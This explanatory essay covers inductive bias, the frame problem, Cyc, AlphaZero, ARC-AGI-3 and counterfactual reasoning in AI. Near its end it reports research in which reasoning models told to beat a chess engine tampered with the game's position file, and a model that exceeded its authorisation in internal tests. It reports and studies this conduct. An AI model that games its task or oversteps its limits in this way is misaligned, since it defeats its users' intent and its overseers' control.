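Zhang and colleagues' 2017 paper is better known for an experiment that made the success of large networks look mysterious. They replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Popular networks learned these labels almost perfectly. Since the labels had no relation to the images, the networks could only memorise them, which was no help on new images. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones.

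In classical learning theory, as we saw with the cubic functions, a good fit is weak evidence that a learner will predict new data well if it chooses from a family that could fit almost any data. A network that can learn random labels has such a family to choose from, so it could easily have fit the true training labels and still predicted new examples badly.

Designers restrain networks during training, for instance by penalising large weights, but these restraints seem to explain little of the networks' success on new cases. When Zhang and colleagues switched off three of them, the networks still did nearly as well on new images. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theory is not wrong. It guarantees that a good fit will carry over to new cases only if the set of functions is small, but a learner can succeed without that guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it benign interpolation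 when a learner fits its training data perfectly, errors included, and still predicts well.

According to several current explanations, a network can compute nearly any function, but training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. Andrew Gordon Wilson's 2025 paper *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different*, which Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, lists three ingredients: a flexible set of functions, a requirement that the chosen function fit the data, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had earlier reproduced the random-label result with Gaussian processes, an older statistical method that is flexible but prefers smooth functions. This is good evidence that benign interpolation does not depend on anything specific to neural networks.

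The two functions from the counting proof show how such a preference differs from a restriction. After seeing that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves, a learner can favour f₁, which maps every number to itself, without excluding f₂, which maps 0 to 9. It will predict that 0 maps to 0. If it then sees that 0 maps to 9, it can switch to f₂. A learner restricted to functions of the form a₁x + a₀ could not switch to f₂.

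Mingard and colleagues tested the difference by preventing their networks from learning any function above a chosen complexity. Raising the limit beyond the complexity of the target hardly affected the network with the strong bias, because it seldom learned the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed. The learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data had an error that rose steadily with the limit.

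Peter Bartlett and colleagues describe the preference differently. They showed that in some simple models, a perfect fit can consist of a smooth part that makes the predictions and a spiky part that fits the errors in the data. The spikes are so narrow that they rarely affect a new case.

### General razor or particular bias?

Wilson connects the bias of neural networks with Occam's razor, as do Mingard and colleagues, and both papers mention the bias's resemblance to Solomonoff's universal prior. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the label "Occam's razor" hides a gap in the explanation. The classical theorem gives a guarantee against overfitting that depends on the size or flexibility of the set of functions a learner chooses from. A learner choosing among ten extremely complicated functions therefore has the same guarantee as one choosing among ten simple functions. The newer explanations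 are about the simplicity of the one function the network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with good predictions, and how simple a function is depends on how we describe it.

The explanation therefore also requires that the functions people want networks to learn are simple in the sense that networks favour. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to support this claim. The first is to argue that the world is simple, but this is a very strong claim, and the best evidence for it may be the success of machine learning, which it is supposed to explain. The second is to argue that people collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, which is plausible for a curated set of images but less so for text gathered from the internet. The third is to study one field at a time, as the philosophers Robert Batterman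 and James Woodward have done by identifying statistical regularities in images that networks are well suited to exploit. This approach seems the most promising, though it means giving up on a general principle.

In his chapter on Solomonoff, Sterkenburg makes a related objection to Mingard and colleagues. Their networks have a prior that resembles the one implied by a popular compression method. He finds this result interesting, but doubts that treating it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity is useful or even meaningful. Mingard and colleagues can reply that other measures of complexity give similar results.

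A rule for the levers can be simple in one of these senses and complex in another. Suppose a player pulls left if left has won an odd number of the last seven rounds. This rule fits in one line of code, so it is simple when measured by program length. But changing the winner of any one of those rounds changes the answer, so the rule is as sensitive to its inputs as a function can be. According to work cited in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, functions from random networks are on average much less sensitive than functions picked at random. A preference for low sensitivity would count heavily against the odd-number rule, even though a preference for short programs would favour it. Similarly, the arithmetic of remainders takes very little code, but *Neural Redshift* treats it as a complex task that benefits from a different bias.

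Together with the results on tables of data, this suggests that standard networks have a particular bias that suits a wide range of problems. It is still unclear why it suits so many, and calling the bias simplicity does not explain it.

### Are the weights premises?

Trained weights shape every output, but they are not purely assumptions, because they derive partly from evidence and an assumption does not. For the lamp and the bell, we could separate what was learned from what was assumed, since the sum of the weights came from the data and their difference came from the starting point. In a large network, nobody can separate them so neatly, because the weights mix learned information with the effects of the initial values and the algorithm. The network also has assumptions outside its weights, which the designer made by choosing the inputs and the architecture.

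The assumptions also differ in how easily data can overturn them. Random networks favour very simple functions, but training on enough examples can make them fit almost any function, including one that memorises random labels. The guess about the bell can change too, but only if some example separates the bell from the lamp. The network that discards position can't learn to read the form, however much data it gets.

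Very few of these assumptions are premises. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. An observer can describe the weights (2.5, −0.5) as the belief that the lamp adds two and a half tokens and the bell takes away half a token, but the network does not represent that statement or reason from it. In Carroll's dialogue, the weights are like whatever takes Achilles from A and B to Z, rather than another line in the notebook.

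A trained network can still have premises. If one part of it estimates how often choosing left is rewarded, and other parts use this estimate in several kinds of decision, the estimate works much like the 0.9 that the player stored. A language model can also write down a supposition and draw conclusions from it. In both cases the weights produce and use the premise but are not premises themselves.

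If we try to remove the seven-input network's assumptions by setting every weight and bias (the constant each unit adds to its sum) to zero, the network gives the same output after every history. If it uses ReLU, ordinary gradient descent cannot fix this. Every hidden unit outputs zero and every connection leading from it has a weight of zero, so a small change to any single weight does not affect the output. Only the bias in the final layer can change. The network can therefore learn which lever pays more often, but it will never learn to switch levers on an alternating machine.

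## What happens when common-sense assumptions are taken out of an AI system?

Setting every weight in a network to zero removes its learned assumptions, but also leaves it able to learn almost nothing new. Researchers who want fewer human assumptions in an AI system are usually more selective. Some write common sense down as statements that people can inspect and correct. Others leave it out of the design and let the system learn for itself. A third group keeps it in the system but has the system set part of it aside while reasoning, as a mathematician does when she supposes something she thinks is false.

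Common-sense assumptions are ordinary beliefs about objects, people and norms that people rely on without stating them. One example is that a cup stays on the table when nobody touches it.

### Writing common sense down

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). It would store facts as sentences of logic and deduce what to do from them, so people could improve its behaviour by telling it things. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. From premises such as "the car is at home" and "one can drive within the county", the program would deduce that he should first walk to his car.

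McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a serious obstacle to this plan, now known as the frame problem, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). To describe an action, a programmer has to state what it changes and, apparently, everything it does not change. Suppose a robot stands at the lever machine in a room where the lamp is on.

1. The robot has a statement about pulling left: if left pays in situation s, then the tray is full in Result(pull left, s), the situation that follows.
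2. It knows that left pays now, so it deduces that the tray will be full.
3. It also needs to know whether the lamp will still be on, and it can't deduce this. A world in which every pull puts out the lamp is consistent with all its statements.
4. The programmer adds another statement: if the lamp is on in s, it is on in Result(pull left, s).
5. The door, the walls and the robot's battery need similar statements, and so does every other action.

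If there are 20 actions and 100 properties, and each action changes two properties, the programmer needs 40 statements about what changes and 1,960 (20 × 98) about what stays the same.

Raymond Reiter found a shorter method in 1991. For each property, the programmer writes one statement that covers all actions. For the lamp, it is

On(lamp, Result(a, s)) if and only if a = switch on, or On(lamp, s) and a ≠ switch off

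Pulling left is a different action from switching the lamp off, so if the lamp was on before the pull, it is still on afterwards. A hundred statements of this kind replace the 2,000. But the statement about the lamp implies that only the switch can affect the lamp, which is false if there is a power cut. Reiter's method requires the assumption that the programmer's list of causes is complete.

McCarthy's own solution was to let a program assume that things are normal. In *Circumscription* (1980), he discussed the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two. No stated condition rules out walking to a bridge upstream and crossing there. Circumscription is a rule for supposing that nothing relevant exists beyond what the premises require. Its conclusions are provisional, so a program that is told about a bridge has to withdraw its conclusion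 that the travellers need the boat. In the formal systems of mathematics, by contrast, a new axiom never removes a theorem.

A system can assume that as few things as possible change and still reach the wrong conclusion. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed this in 1987 with a story in which someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man called Fred. The obvious outcome is that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. But the assumption equally allows the gun to unload itself during the wait, so that Fred survives. Each version has exactly one change after the loading, since Fred dies in the first and the gun becomes unloaded in the second.

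Logicians later found ways to exclude the second version, and many of them regard the technical problem as solved. Philosophers took up the wider problem of how an agent knows what is relevant. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room containing a bomb. The robot starts deducing the consequences of pulling out the wagon that carries the battery, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that this would not change the colour of the walls. An agent that holds all its common sense as premises needs some way to ignore most of them, and giving it another premise to consider cannot provide one.

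### What Cyc achieved

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the largest attempt to write down common sense. Two years later, he estimated that it would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's history, *Cyc* (2025), puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions and 2,000 person-years.

Cyc could answer some questions that require everyday knowledge and show the chain of premises behind each answer, which is still hard to get from a neural network. The Cleveland Clinic used it to turn medical researchers' questions into searches of patient records. But Lenat had expected Cyc to eventually learn most of what it needed by reading, and Liu judges that it never did.

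*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, describes an early failure in which Cyc was given a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had the premise that people have no electrical parts, but it classified "Fred while shaving" as a thing with electrical parts, so it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Cyc's developers all knew that holding a tool does not make it part of your body, but none of them had thought to write that down.

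Lenat's team also gave up on a single consistent set of beliefs. They divided Cyc into contexts called microtheories, so that "vampires do not exist" could be true in the ordinary world and false in the novel *Dracula*. This is useful for reasoning from a premise one rejects, but someone has to decide which ordinary beliefs carry over into the novel, such as that trains run to a timetable, and which do not, such as that everyone casts a reflection.

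Cyc suggests that people can turn a great many assumptions into premises, at great expense, without coming close to listing them all. It is weaker evidence that the list is endless, since a larger or better organised project might have done more.

### What AlphaZero was still given

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example of leaving human knowledge out. David Silver and colleagues (2018) described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. AlphaZero started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, with no human games or opening theory. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

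The paper is open about what the designers supplied.

- **The rules.** AlphaZero could determine exactly which moves were legal, what position each would lead to, and when a game was over.
- **The goal.** A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.
- **The board encoding.** For chess, the input was an 8 × 8 grid with 119 layers. They recorded where each type of piece stood over the last eight positions, along with details such as castling rights.
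- **The search.** During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, following a tree-search method that people had designed.
- **The network type.** It was convolutional, so it applied the same filters all over the board.

The designers also used the typical number of legal moves in each game to decide how much randomness to add to the search, and they ended very long games.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the claim that systems like AlphaZero start from a blank slate, because their programmers had built in tree search and convolution. He concluded that AI needs more built-in structure, and he proposed a list that included representations of objects, places and causes.

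He was right about the blank slate. The recommendation has held up less well, because the most capable systems since then have learned most of what they know about objects and causes from data. But much of that data is text that people wrote, so these systems still absorbed human assumptions through it.

In 2019, DeepMind removed another assumption. Its next system, MuZero, planned with a learned model of the game and played chess about as well as AlphaZero. It still received the result of each game and the legal moves in the current position.

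### Learning from experience without human examples

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems will have to learn mostly from their own actions to go beyond what people know. They suggest basing rewards on measurements of the world, such as exam results or a person's heart rate, though people would still choose which measurements matter.

Recent work has automated even the learning method. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues (2025) let many agents learn in many environments and used the results to improve the agents' learning rule. The resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. The researchers still chose the environments and the form the rule could take.

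In *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to do without human-made exercises. One language model both sets and solves programming problems of three kinds.

- Given the program and the input 3, find the output.
- Given the program and the output 6, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs with their outputs, write the program.

Running the code shows whether an answer is correct, so nobody has to mark it. The problem-setter gets a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This encourages problems that are hard but solvable. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, which is the function f₁ from the counting proof.

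Training raised the average score of a model with seven billion weights on mathematics and programming tests by about 10 percentage points, to about 50 per cent. The model did slightly better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-made problems.

The "zero" refers only to these exercises. The model was a version of Qwen2.5, which had already trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and code, so it began with a great deal of human common sense about what a sensible problem looks like. A network with random weights would almost never write a program that runs, so the problem-setter would have nothing to reward. The code runner also determines what counts as correct, and few questions outside mathematics and programming can be checked this way.

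AlphaZero and Absolute Zero leave out different things. AlphaZero began with no knowledge from human games but had a perfect simulator of a small world. Absolute Zero covers a much wider range of problems and starts from a model trained on human writing.

### A video game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues removed common sense from people, as far as anyone can. They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a princess, and gave players no instructions. They then made versions that hid one kind of cue at a time but kept the underlying game the same.

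| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the recognisable pictures | a little over 4 minutes |
| Pictures have misleading meanings, such as an attractive object that kills the player | about 6 minutes |
| Coloured tiles fill the background, so that objects no longer stand out | over 7 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders no longer look like things to stand on or climb | under 5 minutes |
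| Things that work the same way no longer look alike | over 7 minutes |
| All of these cues hidden together | over 20 minutes |

The most general assumptions mattered most. Players could manage without knowing that a spike is dangerous, since they learned it after one death. They did much worse without the assumption that distinct objects are worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike, because they then learned less from each death.

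Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on several versions of the game. Hiding what the pictures meant, or hiding the objects themselves, made little difference because the agent had no assumptions about them to begin with. But it did slow down when similar things stopped looking alike, probably because its convolutional network treats similar patterns in a similar way.

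The study does not show how a person with no assumptions would play. Even in the hardest version, players knew that they were playing a game, that the arrow keys probably moved something, and that games usually have a way to win.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a more recent benchmark that tests AI systems on small games with familiar cues deliberately removed. Each game uses a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal.

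The designers limit the games to "core knowledge", which covers persistent objects, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. They exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Children typically acquire core knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's contest. The benchmark therefore keeps the assumptions whose removal hurt Dubey's players most and drops most of the others.

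Acting at random does not work in these games. The designers ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that random play could not complete any level after the first. The first level is a tutorial, which random play occasionally completes.

The score measures efficiency. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each level compares an AI system with the second-best of ten people who played the game for the first time, using the formula

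(human actions / AI actions)²

If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores 25 per cent. If the system needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. It gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the person. The figure in "humans solve 100 per cent" is the share of games people completed, so it is not directly comparable with these scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
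| March | best model at release | official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | one of the two harnesses | 100% |

The best ARC-AGI-3 score first reported in March was 0.37 per cent, which ARC Prize raised to 0.50 in a revision of its paper. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, so progress was slow at first. On 17 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and three models from Google and Anthropic above 97 per cent.

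Part of the early failure came from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and its actions back to the game. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material, it completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

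GPT-6 Astra's two scores have a similar explanation. With the Standard harness, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, while the Provider Adapter preserved its reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, listed results may come from either harness, so the scores of 62.7 and 100 per cent may not be comparable.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The rules are premises, because the model wrote them down and planned with them, though it derived them from what it saw rather than assuming them. GPT-6 Astra therefore played very well by using a lot of premises, many of which it learned during the games.

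Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean it did without common sense. The designers removed familiar cues from the games, but the model had still trained on an enormous amount of human material. The format had also been public for months, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles may explain some of the July gain. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its lead over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Some capable models still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both score under 3 per cent on it, though they score 89 per cent on the first ARC benchmark, which consists of static puzzles.

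The games also leave one large assumption in place, which is that there is something to achieve.

### Reasoning from premises that seem false

Suspending an assumption ought to be easier than removing it. In natural deduction, a reasoner can suppose A without believing A. People find this hard when A conflicts with what they know. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people to judge arguments by logic alone. Participants accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 56 per cent when it was unbelievable. They also accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

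Language models make similar mistakes. Marco Valentino and colleagues built a set of syllogisms in which validity and plausibility vary independently (*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, 2025). A valid but implausible argument might run "all birds are fish; all fish can read; so all birds can read". Plausibility often affected the models' judgements of validity. The researchers raised a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points by adjusting its internal activity while it worked. This suggests that some models could already distinguish validity from plausibility but did not fully use the distinction. A competition at the 2026 SemEval workshop, which compares language systems on shared tasks, set the same problem in several languages.

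Khurram Yamin, Gaurav Ghosal and Bryan Wilder (2025) tested a harder task in *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, where a model must combine a supposition with facts it already knows. For example, if Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? To answer, the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. The models often ignored the supposition and answered from memory. Fine-tuning them on such questions did not reliably fix this and often damaged their knowledge of ordinary facts.

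Changing one assumption raises the frame problem again. Supposing that Paris is in Italy does not settle whether the Eiffel Tower moves with the city, stays in France or was never built. A reasoner who suspends one belief must hold most others fixed, just as Neurath's sailors must rely on the rest of their ship while they replace a plank at sea. Logic does not determine which beliefs to hold fixed.

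Familiar assumptions can override even what an image plainly shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered well-known images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The models could give the correct number of stripes for the real logo. On altered images across seven kinds of subject, they counted correctly only 17 per cent of the time on average, and most wrong answers matched the familiar version. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the backgrounds, so the backgrounds had helped prompt the familiar answer.

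All of these results come from models more than a year old, which may do worse than current ones. The improvement on ARC-AGI-3 shows that newer models can adopt strange rules when feedback from a game keeps confirming them, but a supposition in a question comes with no such feedback. Ning's July 2026 results on Witness also hint that the difficulty remained. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game built on common mechanics, but it scored below its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

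### The case for removal

Human assumptions can be wrong, and a system that starts with them may never get past them. DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on human experts' moves and the other through self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second beat it at Go within a day of training.

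Assumptions can also prevent discoveries. Dubey and colleagues made a second game with hidden rewards. Nearly all the human players headed straight for the princess and missed them, while an agent that moved at random found many more. The players' assumption was reasonable, because space that looks empty in a video game usually contains nothing.

Hand-built knowledge often fails to transfer. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness people had designed for that game, and 0 per cent on a game they had not prepared for. Ebtekar and colleagues quote Sutton's conclusion from decades of such cases that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". Every learner needs some bias, so Sutton's advice makes sense as a preference for general methods of search and learning over detailed human beliefs, but not as a recommendation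 to build in nothing.

Developers may also want to remove assumptions that reflect social bias. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues found that a program that learned word meanings from web text associated women's names with family and men's with careers. Such associations are hard to remove. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg reported in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that two popular methods mostly hid the bias, because words with the same stereotype still clustered together. Someone also has to decide which associations to remove. The fact that most nurses are women is useful for estimating demand for uniforms but is a bad basis for choosing whom to hire. The statistics are the same in both cases, so the decision requires a view about fairness, which is itself a human assumption.

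The main drawback of starting with fewer assumptions is that a system needs more experience. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, so this is about 240 lifetimes of chess. That much trial and error is practical in a simulator, where losing does no harm, but not for a system that learns to drive or to treat patients. Such a system should not have to injure people to learn that they can be injured.

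### What an instruction leaves unsaid

Common sense also limits what an instruction permits. Someone who asks an agent to collect as many tokens as possible by evening does not expect it to open the machine with a crowbar. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues noted that this problem resembles the frame problem. A user cannot list everything an agent should leave unchanged, just as McCarthy's programmer could not list everything an action leaves unchanged.

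AlphaZero did not need to understand fair play, because it could make only legal moves. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) gave language models more freedom in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. They told each model to beat a strong chess engine and gave it access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of its matches, for example by rewriting the file that stored the position. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 per cent.

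In one match, o1-preview reasoned that the task was to win, and not necessarily to win fairly. It recognized the unstated limit but ignored it. Having the belief was not enough, just as it was not enough for the mind that believes rescuing a toddler is "fuzzle" and doesn't move. An agent can therefore fail to respect a limit either because it never learned it or because it learned it without being disposed to act on it.

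Less dramatic gaps are common. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Chenyang Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied instructions that omit requirements users care about. Language models met 41.1 per cent of the unstated requirements anyway, but behaviour that depended on a guess was twice as likely to get worse when the model or wording changed. Adding every requirement to the instructions did not reliably help, because the models had trouble following so many at once, which is roughly what happened to the robot with the bomb.

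An agent can also ask for missing information. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed important details from reports of real software faults and let agents question a simulated user who knew those details. Asking improved the agents' success rate by up to 74 per cent compared with working from the incomplete report. But the agents were poor at recognising when a report was incomplete, so they often did not ask unless told to.

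Knowing when to ask takes common sense too. Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files. Deleting them is worth 1 if the user would approve and −20 if not, and asking first subtracts 0.2 for lost time. Let p be the probability that the user would approve.

- Deleting without asking is worth p − 20(1 − p).
- Asking first, and deleting only with approval, is worth p − 0.2.

Asking is better whenever p is below 0.99. With p = 0.9, deleting without asking is worth −1.1 and asking is worth 0.7. To estimate p and the −20, the agent needs some idea of what people usually mind. Without that knowledge, it can only ask about everything or about nothing. Asking too much can also disrupt the work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that the model, which had just got a perfect score on the games, interrupted long tasks with odd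 questions.

Greater ability has not solved the problem of keeping AI systems within limits. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The Reuters report does not establish why, and a model can exceed its authority even when it fully understands what it is authorised to do.

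Removing an assumption can therefore help or do harm, depending mostly on which assumption it is. The Go network played better without human beliefs about which moves are good, and those beliefs were easy to test because every game ended in a win or a loss. A belief about what a user would mind can't be tested that way until the agent has already done the damage. A designer can leave out beliefs about which moves are good and still block forbidden ones, as AlphaZero's designers did by allowing only legal moves. But nobody can list every action to block for an agent that can run any command on a computer, so its designer has to rely partly on what the agent has learned from people.
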